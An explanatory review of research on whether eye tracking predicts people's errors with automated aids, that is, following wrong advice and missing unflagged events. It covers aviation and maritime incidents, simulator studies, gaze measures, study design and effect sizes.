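# Gaze as a predictor of errors with automated aids: following wrong advice and missing unflagged events

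## Automated aids, the two errors and what eye tracking records

An automated aid is a system that gives a person an alert, a diagnosis or a recommendation. Examples include a cockpit warning panel, software that marks suspicious spots on an X-ray, and an AI model that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor. The person normally makes the final decision and can check the aid's output against the source data, which is the information behind it, such as instrument readings, an image or a text. Consulting the source data before accepting the output is called verification.

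People use automated aids because good ones are right most of the time. When an aid fails, a person may follow its wrong advice or miss an event because it gave no warning. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have used eye tracking to test whether people make these errors because they look too little at the source data.

### Two kinds of error

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an early case of airline pilots following a wrong diagnosis. In simulator trials, they flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flight, the experimenters reminded them of five other indicators of a real engine fire. During the flight, the crew alerting system, which reports engine faults on a screen, falsely reported an engine fire, and nearly all the pilots shut the engine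 down. On a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

On June 10, 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island after its officers missed a navigation fault. The ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard and was about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1995) explains why the autopilot gave no alarm. The GPS receiver's antenna cable had separated, and the receiver had switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading and ignores wind and current. The autopilot compared the GPS position with its own dead-reckoning estimate and would have sounded a loud alarm if the two had differed by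 more than 200 meters. But both estimates now came from the same speed and compass inputs, so they matched, and the ship drifted for more than 30 hours. The GPS receiver did chirp for less than a second, but it was behind a wall about 15 feet from the navigation console.

The officers relied mainly on the GPS before the grounding. When they checked a separate radio-navigation unit, the Loran-C, afterward, it showed their true position. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) lists the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge system among the probable causes, along with inadequate training and poor design. It also describes how the second officer did not see a buoy where he expected one, and how lookouts reported a flashing red light and then blue and white water ahead. He acknowledged the reports but did nothing. An eye tracker on the bridge could have recorded that nobody was reading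 the Loran-C, but it could not have explained why an officer failed to act on a warning he had already heard.

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, introduced the terms "omission error" and "commission error" in the 1990s. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on that research, Skitka defined an omission error as failing to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it. She defined a commission error as following an automated directive or warning without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it.

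The "or" in the definition of commission errors joins two behaviors that differ in gaze. A pilot who wrongly shuts down an engine on an aid's advice may never have looked at the engine temperature, or may have read it, found it normal and shut the engine down anyway. Skitka treated these as competing explanations, in which people either cut their analysis short and never seek the other information, or notice it and discount it in favor of the aid. For a test of gaze, it is safer to define a commission error only by its outcome, as following a wrong recommendation, and to treat how the person came to follow it as an open question.

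The two errors also differ in when a person can check for them. A wrong recommendation arrives at a known time, and the person has to verify it before responding. Because no signal marks an unflagged fault, the person most likely to catch it is someone who keeps looking while nothing seems wrong.

### The early simulator studies

Skitka measured both errors in 80 students, who each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target, reported passing certain points on a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on another six. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

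Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 percent), compared with 0.18 (3 percent) for students without it. The report's discussion section gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65 percent, which is inconsistent with the report's own means. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives (about 65 percent), and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

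The omission result is stronger than the commission result because both groups faced identical events and differed only in whether they had the aid. Commission errors don't allow this comparison, since a person without an aid cannot follow one. The 65 percent is therefore a base rate for one task and one group of students, and it is little evidence of how often trained staff would make the same error. An aid that fails on 12 events in 100 is also much less reliable than most aids in service.

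The students missed two in five of the events the aid failed to announce, even though they underrated its reliability. On average they estimated that it announced 81 percent of events, when the true figure was 94 percent. An inflated opinion of the aid's reliability therefore does not explain why they were less watchful. Skitka inferred the drop in vigilance from the missed events and had no record of where the students had been looking.

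In a follow-up with 144 students, working alone or in pairs, those taught about both errors followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 for those given the usual instructions. The training did not reduce omission errors, which averaged 1.85 of six across all conditions. Neither error fell reliably when students were told that they must verify, saw the word "Verify" beside each directive, or worked with a second crew member. Since training reduced only one of the two errors, there is no reason to assume that gaze will predict both equally well.

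### Complacency and automation bias

This literature also uses the terms complacency and automation bias. Complacency comes from research on people who monitor automated processes. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, found that most definitions share three elements: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some standard requires, and performs worse as a result. Automation bias comes from research on decision aids. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of airline pilots, used the term for omission and commission errors that arise when people treat automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that they defer to the aid as a mental shortcut. The term is now used well beyond aviation. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy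 research center at Georgetown University, applies it to people who rely too much on AI systems.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey joined the two lines of research in a 2010 review, arguing that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is the common element. A complacent operator gives too little attention to the automated process, and a biased decision maker gives too little to information that would contradict the aid. People with several tasks shift their attention from the automated ones to those they must do by hand. Merritt and colleagues point out that the effect may appear only when manual and automated tasks compete for attention. Someone who only has to watch the automation has little reason to look elsewhere.

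This account makes eye tracking attractive because it turns a vague criticism of the operator into something measurable. Researchers have often classed people as complacent because they missed a failure or caught it late. Merritt and colleagues call this somewhat circular. If missing the fault is the evidence of complacency, then complacency cannot explain why the person missed it. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring where people look separately from whether they make an error.

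Alberdi et al. (2009) object that a term like "over-reliance" suggests a misunderstanding of what goes wrong, because several different mechanisms can produce an omission error with an alerting system. This misunderstanding leads organizations to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address every cause. Their objection is a good reason to use "omission error" and "commission error" for what happened, and "complacency" and "automation bias" only for proposed explanations.

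Asking people what they looked at is a poor substitute for recording it. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, recounts that pilots in the simulator studies justified the shutdown by citing several indicators that they "remembered" confirming the engine fire, but that had not been there. A researcher with only the pilots' testimony would have concluded that they had verified the warning.

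### What an eye tracker records

Most eye trackers film the eyes under infrared light and calculate, many times a second, the point on the display where the person is looking, called a gaze point. A tracker that takes 30 measurements a second produces a gaze point every 33 milliseconds, according to *Meaning of Gaze Behaviors in Individuals' Perception and Interpretation*. Faster devices produce one every 4 milliseconds.

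Software then groups neighboring gaze points into fixations, which are short pauses of the eye on one spot. Between fixations, the eye makes quick jumps called saccades. Only the fovea, a small pit in the retina, gives sharp vision, and a fixation points it at what the person wants to see in detail. *Vision toolkit part 2. features and metrics for assessing oculomotor signal* lists tremors, slow drifts and tiny saccades that continue during a fixation, so the software needs a rule for how much movement still counts as a pause.

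These rules vary. A study of how people look at faces, *Depressive symptoms and visual attention to others' eyes in healthy individuals*, required the gaze to stay within 1 degree of visual angle for at least 100 milliseconds. On a screen 60 centimeters away, that is a circle about two centimeters across. A consumer study, *Desired and Undesired Effects of Energy Labels*, accepted pauses of 80 milliseconds within a spread of 100 pixels. The same recording would yield somewhat different fixations under the two rules.

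To connect fixations with the task, the researcher draws areas of interest, which are regions of the display such as a single gauge or one part of a scan. Dwell time is the total time a person spends fixating one of these areas. If someone looks at an oil-pressure gauge three times, for 200, 300 and 250 milliseconds, the fixation count is three and the dwell time is 750 milliseconds. Some researchers, including those who ran the face study, also add the time of saccades that land in the area, so dwell times are not always comparable across papers. The tracker's precision limits how finely the researcher can divide the display. The device in the face study was accurate to 0.4 degrees, about four millimeters at 60 centimeters, and two readings closer together than that would be hard to tell apart.

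Inferring attention from gaze relies on the eye-mind hypothesis, which holds that what people look at is "in most cases" also what they pay attention to (*Desired and Undesired Effects of Energy Labels*). The assumption is fairly safe for small print or a needle on a dial, because people have to point the fovea at such things to read them. But people can notice a flashing red lamp at the edge of vision without ever fixating it, so an absence of fixations does not prove that they were unaware of it. They can also fixate one thing while thinking about another.

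### The hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis is that people look less at the source data after an aid has repeatedly been right. When the aid then fails, they would not have seen the evidence against it, so they would follow the wrong advice or miss the unflagged event.

Each link in the chain needs its own evidence. Merritt and colleagues cite research in which complacency was more likely with highly reliable systems, and eye-tracking studies in which people who missed automation failures had looked less at the relevant part of the screen. This pattern fits the chain, but some trait could also cause both the reduced looking and the errors. In the study of airline pilots by Mosier and colleagues, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. The checking may have prevented the errors, or conscientious pilots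 may check more and also do other things better. When the experimenters tried to create accountability, it had no significant effect on performance, and the favorable result came only from post hoc analyses.

Even if the chain holds, looking less may be sensible. Checking a gauge that the aid already monitors takes attention from something else, and a person who seldom checks a reliable aid may be close to the best rate. Skitka's students gained about 11 correct responses from the aid on the 88 events it handled properly and lost about six on the 12 where it failed, so they came out ahead overall. Gaze could therefore predict who errs when the aid fails without showing that anyone had monitored badly.

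The other rival explanation is that people can look at something without noticing it. In *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2023) distinguish six senses in which a person might fail to see. A familiar case is the driver who looks toward a motorcycle at an intersection and does not see it. If many errors with automated aids are of this kind, people who err will fixate the source data about as often as people who do not, and counting fixations will not distinguish the two groups.

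## How to design a test of whether gaze predicts errors

To test the hypothesis, a researcher makes an aid fail, records where people looked beforehand, and compares the people who erred with those who did not. Poor design choices can create a false link between gaze and errors or hide a real one.

### Staging the failure

An aid can fail by giving wrong advice or by giving none. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared these failures in a task where people diagnosed faults in a simulated environmental control system. The aid worked perfectly for several trials, then gave one group a wrong diagnosis and another group no diagnosis. A control group worked without an aid throughout. Both failures hurt performance. Wrong advice reduced diagnostic accuracy much more than missing advice did, but people whose advice was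 missing took longer.

In earlier comparisons of wrong and missing advice, people expected one kind of failure more than the other, so nobody could separate the effect of the kind of failure from the effect of surprise. Wickens and colleagues avoided this by testing each kind on a group that had not yet experienced a failure.

In their missing-advice condition, they measured how fast and how accurately people diagnosed a fault. This doesn't quite test omission errors, in which people miss the fault itself. To study these errors, a researcher has to keep the aid silent while a fault develops, so that nothing prompts people to look.

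*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) included both kinds of failure in one session. In it, 24 engineering students supervised AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system, with an aid that raised an alarm for each fault and suggested a diagnosis. Over 100 minutes the system developed 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, raised no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last. In training, half of the students had experienced two faults that the aid failed to report, and the other half had only been warned that it might fail. Of the students who had only been warned, 80 percent made an omission error on the first fault without an alarm and 22 percent on the second.

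Failures are hard to stage mainly because people change how they work after the first one. Real aids fail rarely, so a realistic test has a single failure after a long run of correct outputs, which gives only one yes-or-no outcome per participant. Adding failures gives more data, but the change in behavior affects every outcome after the first.

Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, describes a strict version of the single-failure test. People controlled a simulated robotic arm with the help of a guidance line. After several hours of practice and six trials of perfect guidance, the line led the arm into a table on the seventh trial. The experimenters also disabled the proximity warning on that trial, so no alarm could alert someone who was not watching.

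At the other extreme, *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what looked like AI advice. The advice was correct on the first 10 images, to build credibility, and wrong on 12 of the next 40. This gives 12 outcomes per reader and 324 in all, but outcomes from the same reader tend to be similar. If any two of them correlate at 0.3, the total is divided by 1 + (12 − 1) × 0.3, or 4.3, so the 324 outcomes carry about as much information about differences between readers as 75 independent ones.

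An aid that is wrong on 12 of 40 cases is also a poor aid. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research that an aid may leave people worse off than no aid if its reliability is below about 70 to 75 percent, and the aid was only 70 percent reliable on the later mammograms. Readers who catch a few early errors may start to check everything. The review adds that the software was a simulation, so the study measured how radiologists respond to what they believe is AI advice. Its figures do not carry over directly to a working clinic.

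Frequent failures are still better for studying how one person's behavior varies across conditions. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people each monitored three displays whose automation was 70, 85 and 95 percent reliable, under high and low workload. A single-failure design would have needed a separate group for every combination of reliability and workload.

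A possible compromise is to give each participant one silent fault and one wrong diagnosis. In a study by Bahner and colleagues, students who had met silent faults in training looked at more data while the aid reported nothing wrong than the other students did (19.1 against 14.4 information requests a minute). They did not check the aid's diagnoses any more thoroughly, and they were about as likely to follow the wrong one. An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper found that people who had met wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more but did not monitor more between alarms. If people distrust only the function that failed, each participant can provide two outcomes, both roughly equivalent to a response to a first failure. But 23 students with usable data are too few to rule out some distrust spreading to the other function, so half of the participants should meet the failures in the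 opposite order.

The number of correct diagnoses before the wrong one seems to matter less than the absence of earlier failures. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, gave 88 students on the same simulator either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a wrong one. Six of 44 students followed the wrong diagnosis after the short run and five of 44 after the long run. Half of the students had also received a wrong diagnosis at the start. Two of these 44 followed the later wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the other 44. Five correct diagnoses took half an hour and 20 took two hours, so the shorter run saves an hour and a half per session. But with only 11 errors, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of run length.

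Several other features of that experiment are worth copying. The students had to pass a test of diagnosing faults without the aid, so ignorance probably didn't cause their wrong answers. The experimenters told everyone to expect five blocks but stopped earlier, so nobody could guess which fault would be the last. The students also had to record a carbon dioxide reading every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) that complacency depends on competing tasks of this kind, so including them is close to essential.

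Making a task realistic can introduce a confound. *Transparent systems, opaque results* used a ship-navigation task in which the aid erred more often on harder trials, because real aids probably do. People may also look longer at hard problems, so if a researcher pools all the trials, longer looking could go with more errors even if it helps on every trial. Researchers can avoid this by comparing trials of equal difficulty.

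### Choosing the gaze measure

The eye tracker records thousands of fixations, and the researcher has to reduce them to a number for each person or each decision. The table lists five ways to do it.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Any fixation on the decisive item | Yes or no: did the eyes land on the reading that contradicts the aid? | Whether the person took the reading in |
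| Share of necessary items inspected | Items fixated, divided by items needed to verify the advice | How carefully the person read each item |
| Total dwell time on the source data | Sum of all fixations on it, in seconds | Whether the time went to the right items |
| Dwell time per item | Total dwell time divided by the number of items fixated | Items that the person never fixated |
| Share of dwell time on the advice | Time on the advice, divided by time on the advice and the source data together | Whether the person looked at the source data for long enough |

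Who appears more careful can depend on which of these measures is used. Suppose that verifying a diagnosis takes five readings and that only the fifth contradicts the aid. One person spends 2 seconds on each of the first four readings and stops, while another spends 0.6 seconds on each of the five. The first person looks more thorough by total dwell time (8 seconds versus 3) and by dwell per item, although only the second has seen the reading that contradicts the aid.

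The hypothesis is about people who never see the evidence against the aid. The first two measures in the table fit it best, so one of them should normally be the main measure. Reichenbach and colleagues found that students who had met an early failure inspected 97.4 percent of the necessary readings on later faults, compared with 92.0 percent for the others, while the two groups' verification times did not differ significantly. Recording only time would have missed the difference in inspection. However, when nearly everyone inspects nearly everything, little variation is left to predict errors with.

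The researcher also has to define "decisive item" carefully. In AutoCAMS, some faults look alike on any single reading, and a person can tell them apart only by comparing readings. A fixation on one reading is then no evidence of verification, so the researcher has to list every reading a person must see.

Dwell time is harder to interpret because people also look longer at things that are hard to read. *Visual sampling processes revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes an early study of 40 pilots landing aircraft. Fitts and his co-workers took the number of fixations on an instrument as a sign of its importance and their length as a sign of how hard it was to read. If they were right, a long dwell time may reflect a badly designed gauge or a confused reader. Similarly, the share of dwell time on the advice rises when the advice is long or badly worded.

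The two AutoCAMS experiments recorded mouse clicks instead of gaze. Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, then appeared for 10 seconds. Click studies like these are good evidence about verification but only indirect evidence about gaze. A click is a clear sign that someone wanted the information, but it does not prove they read it. Clicking also takes more effort than glancing, so people may check less than they would on an open display.

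A researcher should name the main measure before collecting data. Five measures in two time windows make ten tests, and at the usual 5 percent threshold, ten independent tests have a 40 percent chance of producing at least one false positive. Gaze measures are correlated, so the real risk is lower but still well above 5 percent.

### Choosing the time window

For a wrong recommendation, the natural measurement window runs from when the recommendation appears until the person responds. Reichenbach and colleagues counted readings from the time of the alarm until the student confirmed or rejected the diagnosis. At that moment they stopped the simulation and asked the student what the readings had shown.

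Unflagged events are harder to test, because people who miss the event never respond to it. Dwell time on the faulty gauge cannot predict detection if it includes fixations made after the person noticed the fault. Suppose a fault is visible for 60 seconds and two people each look at the gauge for one second in the first 10 seconds. One notices the fault and spends another 20 seconds studying the gauge to work out what is wrong. The other notices nothing and moves on. If the test counts all fixations while the fault is visible, their dwell times are 21 seconds and 1 second, but that difference arose entirely after the first person noticed the fault.

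Ending the window when a participant detects the fault does not fully solve the problem. Participants who detect the fault then have shorter windows than those who miss it, and their windows always include the look with which they noticed it. Eisma and colleagues also showed 86 students videos of six dials and found that the chance of looking at a dial depended on the angle and speed of its pointer, so once a fault moves a pointer, some of the looking is a reaction to the fault.

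The safest window for measuring gaze therefore ends when the fault begins. Bahner and colleagues counted information requests in the 120 seconds of normal operation before each fault. Such a window measures a person's monitoring habit but not where they looked at the critical moment, so it may show a weaker link with errors. Researchers who need the period after the fault begins can use a time-to-event analysis, which estimates at each moment whether people who have looked more so far are more likely to notice the fault next.

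Wrong advice poses a milder form of the same problem. Someone who finds a diagnosis odd may, because of that suspicion, both check it more and reject it. Gaze before the response would then predict the error even if the habit of checking did not help prevent it. One solution is to measure checking on earlier occasions, when the aid was right and gave no cause for suspicion. Bahner and colleagues did this with the first nine faults. On those faults, students who later followed the wrong diagnosis had checked 49 percent of the relevant readings, compared with 89 percent for students who later rejected it.

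The rule also applies to questionnaires. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, trust rose over the first three blocks, then fell sharply after the first failure to slightly below its starting level. To test whether gaze improves the prediction of errors beyond reported trust, researchers have to collect the trust ratings before the failure.

### How much looking is enough

To show that people who erred had also looked too little, a researcher needs a standard for how often they should have looked. The best-known one comes from John Senders, who studied in the 1960s how people watch instruments. He started from the bandwidth of a signal, roughly the highest frequency at which it fluctuates. Under the sampling theorem, reconstructing a signal of bandwidth W from separate readings requires at least 2W readings a second. An observer therefore has to look about once a second at a needle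 with a bandwidth of 0.48 hertz, and about once every 17 seconds at one with a bandwidth of 0.03 hertz.

Senders tested the rule on small groups with a great deal of practice. In his 1964 experiment, five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. Eisma and colleagues give the line that best fits his data:

glances per second = 0.05 + 2.44W

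This is close to the theoretical 2W. But when five other students watched six dials, the line was much flatter:

glances per second = 0.18 + 0.61W

On this line, people looked at the fastest dial about 0.47 times a second, half the rate the theorem requires, and at the slowest dial about every 5 seconds, more than three times as often as necessary. They may have returned to the slow dials because they had forgotten the readings. They may also have been able to see a pointer's speed as well as its position, in which case W looks a second would be enough. That would fit the rate for the fastest dial, but it cannot explain why the two experiments gave such different slopes.

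The students in the 2018 replication behaved much like those in Senders's original experiments. They also came closer to the theoretical rates when the fast dials were in the middle of the display than at its edges. Layout alone therefore changes how often people look at an instrument. This agrees with SEEV, a model Wickens uses to predict where operators look. In SEEV, a region attracts more looks if it stands out (salience), things often happen there (expectancy) and they matter (value), and fewer if it takes a large eye movement to reach (effort). He notes that people rarely look at slow-changing displays at the edge of the workspace, even when they value the information.

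Good automation often makes readings steadier, which lowers their bandwidth. If an autopilot halves the bandwidth of the altitude reading, the pilot needs half as many looks under Senders's rule. A well-calibrated pilot would therefore look less often after the automation takes over, so a researcher cannot call a fall in fixations complacency without further evidence.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that complacency means sampling a source of information less often than the optimal rate, whether or not the person misses anything. Someone who divides attention perfectly among several instruments will sometimes be looking at the wrong one when a brief fault occurs, and a careless person may happen to be looking at the right one. They wrote that to infer complacency from a missed fault is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when the design of the system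 may be responsible (quoted in *Complacency*, a discussion of the term by the safety consultancy Aerossurance).

Comparing how often people check the automation with an optimal rate can change the conclusion about whether they are complacent. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* models the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and includes a penalty for departing from it. Applied to data from earlier experiments, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored inefficiently. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

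The weak point is the word "optimal". In that model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, but other models would give a different answer. In Carbonell's model, as Eisma and colleagues describe it, the risk of ignoring an instrument depends on how likely it is to cross its limit and how serious that would be, and the risk grows until the person looks again. By that logic, people should check less often when an aid makes trouble less likely. A researcher who says that people looked too little has to state how likely and how serious they assumed the trouble to be, because the conclusion depends on those assumptions.

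For a single recommendation, checking is worthwhile if the chance that the aid is wrong, multiplied by the harm from following wrong advice, outweighs the time spent checking. Suppose an aid is wrong once in 100 cases, an error takes half an hour to fix, and a check takes 20 seconds and always catches the error. Each check then saves 18 seconds on average but takes 20. People who skip it are behaving sensibly, even though they will make every one of the errors. If the error could kill a patient, checking is worthwhile every time by the same calculation.

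If no such calculation is defensible, the researcher can still report whether gaze predicts errors without using the word "complacent". Bahner and colleagues used a more modest standard, a list of the readings a person needs to verify each diagnosis. This list defines complete verification but does not show whether complete verification is worth the time.

### Effect size and sample size

A significance test tells a researcher whether chance alone could plausibly explain a difference, but it gives no direct measure of how large the difference is. Studies of gaze and errors report size in four main ways:

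- The standardized difference, d, is the gap between the average gaze score of people who erred and that of people who did not, divided by the standard deviation within the groups.
- The correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely gaze scores and errors go together across people.
- The odds ratio compares the odds of an error, meaning errors divided by non-errors, in two groups or at two levels of gaze.
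- The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random error above a random non-error, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

Readers can often convert a published result themselves. Bahner and colleagues report an F value, a common test statistic, of 15.01 for the difference in earlier checking between the students who followed the wrong diagnosis and those who rejected it. About 17 students followed it and 6 did not. For two groups of sizes n₁ and n₂,

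d = √(F × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

which gives a d of about 1.8 and corresponds to an r of 0.65. If checking scores have a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in both groups, the AUC is 0.90.

That is a very large effect, but a sample of 23 is too small to estimate it precisely. The 95 percent confidence interval for d runs from roughly 0.8 to 2.9. With these group sizes, any d below about 1.0 would not have been significant. Significant links found in small studies therefore tend to look large, even when the true link is modest.

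An odds ratio compares the odds of an error in two groups. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, 9 students with no earlier failure erred and 35 did not, so their odds of erring were 9/35. The odds for students with an earlier failure were 2/42. The odds ratio is therefore 5.4, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.1 to 27. The ratio of the error rates is slightly lower, at 4.5, and the gap between the two ratios widens when errors are common. For a continuous measure such as dwell time, an odds ratio means little without its unit, because the ratio for one extra second differs from the ratio for one extra standard deviation.

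Before running a single-failure test, a researcher should work out the smallest difference that it could reliably find. With the usual 5 percent significance threshold and 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, the smallest difference is approximately

d = 2.80 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Suppose 25 of 73 participants notice the failure and 48 miss it. The square root is then 0.247, so the smallest detectable d is about 0.69. This is equivalent to an r of 0.31 or an AUC that also happens to be 0.69. With an effect this size, the odds of an error double for each standard deviation decrease in looking. If the true effect is smaller, the test has less than the target 80 percent chance of detecting it, so a negative result would not show that gaze is irrelevant. Detecting a d of 0.4 with the same split would take about 218 people.

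The split between participants who err and those who don't matters as much as the total number. Reichenbach and colleagues had 88 students, more than in this example, but only 11 followed the wrong advice. A comparison of those 11 with the other 77 could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.9 or larger. Researchers can use pilot tests to adjust the task until about half of the participants err. Recording how long participants take to notice a fault, as well as whether they notice it, also provides more information from each person.

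When each participant faces repeated failures of the aid, the data can show two separate links between gaze and errors. People who generally look less may make more errors, and any one person may make more errors on the occasions when he or she looks less. A regression can estimate both links if it separates each person's average gaze from the departures from that average. Only the link between people helps an employer decide whom to train, while a system that warns users during a task depends on the link within a person. Even if such a system has a good AUC, most of its warnings may be false when errors are rare.

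## Missed events in monitoring tasks when the aid gives no warning

Omission errors arise mostly in monitoring work, where a person watches a radar screen, instruments or camera feeds while an automated aid checks for problems. According to the attention account, having an aid makes people look less at the source data, and people who look less miss more of the events the aid fails to report. Evidence for one of these claims does not support the other. An aid could make everyone look half as much without affecting who notices a fault, and some people could look less than others for reasons unrelated to the aid.

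### Whether an aid reduces looking

In 2011 and 2012, aircraft over Sweden sometimes came closer together than the rules allow, although the controllers' automated conflict detection tool was working as designed. Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014) investigated why in an eye-tracking field study, *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*. They suggest that controllers may face a trade-off between searching for conflicts themselves and examining the potential conflicts that the tool presents.

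This trade-off can occur without complacency, because a controller who distrusts the tool and carefully checks everything it lists also has less time to search the rest of the radar screen. An eye tracker would record much the same pattern for complacent and distrustful controllers, with more time on the tool's output and less on everything else. If Lundberg and colleagues are right, teaching controllers to be more suspicious of the tool could cause more omission errors, because they would spend longer on its list.

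Experiments can isolate the effect of an aid by comparing the same job with and without it. In 2005, Metzger and Parasuraman had experienced controllers use an aid that detects conflicts between aircraft in a simulation of Free Flight, a scheme in which pilots share responsibility for decisions with controllers. The aid was reliable in one experiment and inaccurate in the other. The reliable aid improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. Twenty aircraft form 190 pairs that might conflict, so a controller with a good aid has far fewer comparisons to make and less reason to look at each aircraft.

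Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) examined scanning and detection together in *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*. Merritt and colleagues cite their work as evidence that complacency is more likely when nobody explains the automation's behavior to its users. Someone who knows when an aid tends to fail can watch closely at those times and less closely at others, so they could look less on average and still detect failures better.

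People who use AI agents describe looking away while the agent works. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI before running an experiment on programmers. One described giving an agent a prompt, doing something else and coming back only to inspect the result. Another scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent ran in the background. Several said they watched less closely because of repeated success or low stakes, so they were often saving effort deliberately. But these are recollections, and some participants said they had noticed their inattention only after something went wrong.

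The 96 participants in *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* divided their visual attention about equally among displays that were 70, 85 and 95 percent reliable, although the least reliable automation was wrong six times as often as the most reliable. Their detection of failures also hardly varied with reliability. The researchers concluded that people monitoring several automated displays tend to trust the system as a whole instead of judging each display separately. Studies of whether reliability reduces looking should therefore compare separate groups of people, because differences between displays at one workstation may not appear even if the effect is real.

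The same experiment suggests that the amount of looking alone does not explain omission errors. Participants overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, even though they spread their attention evenly over the displays. A likely reason is that only a false alarm prompts people to check. Detection was also worse under high workload, as the attention account predicts.

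Long waits between interventions also affect people's gaze. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, had 12 people supervise an autopilot on a simplified cockpit display for about 90 minutes. Altitude, speed, heading and flap position constantly drifted slightly. Every 8 to 92 seconds, the autopilot changed one of them sharply for three seconds, without an alert. Participants had to notice the change and judge whether it went in the same direction as the previous one, as it was supposed to.

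After longer waits, people made fewer saccades and fewer, longer fixations in the four seconds before the change. The effects were small. In the fitted models, people made about 10 percent fewer saccades and 9 percent fewer fixations after the longest waits than after the shortest, and they responded about a quarter of a second more slowly.

By the models' estimates, people blinked about 64 percent more often in the last tenth of the session than in the first, and their blinks were about 22 percent longer. But they were no slower or less accurate by then, so a supervisor who took frequent blinking as a sign of coming errors would have intervened near the end of the session without need.

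### Whether people who look less miss more

Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Perfect Automation*, tested this claim with automation that hardly ever failed. Seventy-three people monitored three search feeds for 40 minutes, during which the automation missed one event and raised one false alarm. Thirty-four percent of participants identified the miss, and 67 percent identified the false alarm.

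Two-thirds of the participants therefore made an omission error, twice the share who failed to detect the false alarm. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the detection rates are roughly 24 to 46 percent for the unflagged event and 56 to 77 percent for the false alarm, so chance variation among participants is unlikely to explain the gap. But each rate comes from a single event, and the unflagged event may have been harder to see. This is less of a concern because the ratio was similar in the 2019 experiment, where participants encountered many failures.

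Participants who detected the failures looked longer at the center feed and moved their eyes to it significantly more often. Those who identified the false alarm also had a more complex scan pattern, meaning roughly that their eyes moved around the display in a less predictable order.

The abstract gives no effect sizes for these differences, but their significance sets a lower limit on their size in the sample. With 73 people split about 25 to 48, an ordinary t-test is significant only if the sample d is at least about 0.5, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.64. The limit is the same for the false alarm, where the split was about 49 to 24. The true differences could be smaller, because significant results from samples of this size tend to be exaggerated.

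It is harder to establish that the extra looking came before detection. The researchers measured scan complexity over the two minutes centered on the failure, so half of the window came afterward. Someone who doubted the false alarm would have looked around to check it, which would have made the scan pattern more complex. The abstract gives no time window for the dwell times or the transitions to the center feed. These results therefore show that looking and detection were associated, but not that careful looking led to detection.

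Someone who sweeps back and forth across three feeds in a row looks at the middle one twice as often as at either of the others. More transitions to the center feed among people who detected the failures could therefore mean that they were interested in that feed, or only that they kept sweeping while others moved their eyes less.

Trust rose among participants who did not detect the failures and fell among those who did. A person who misses a failure sees no sign that the aid has failed, and so has no reason to watch more closely. Omission errors may persist in real work because the people who make them often never find out.

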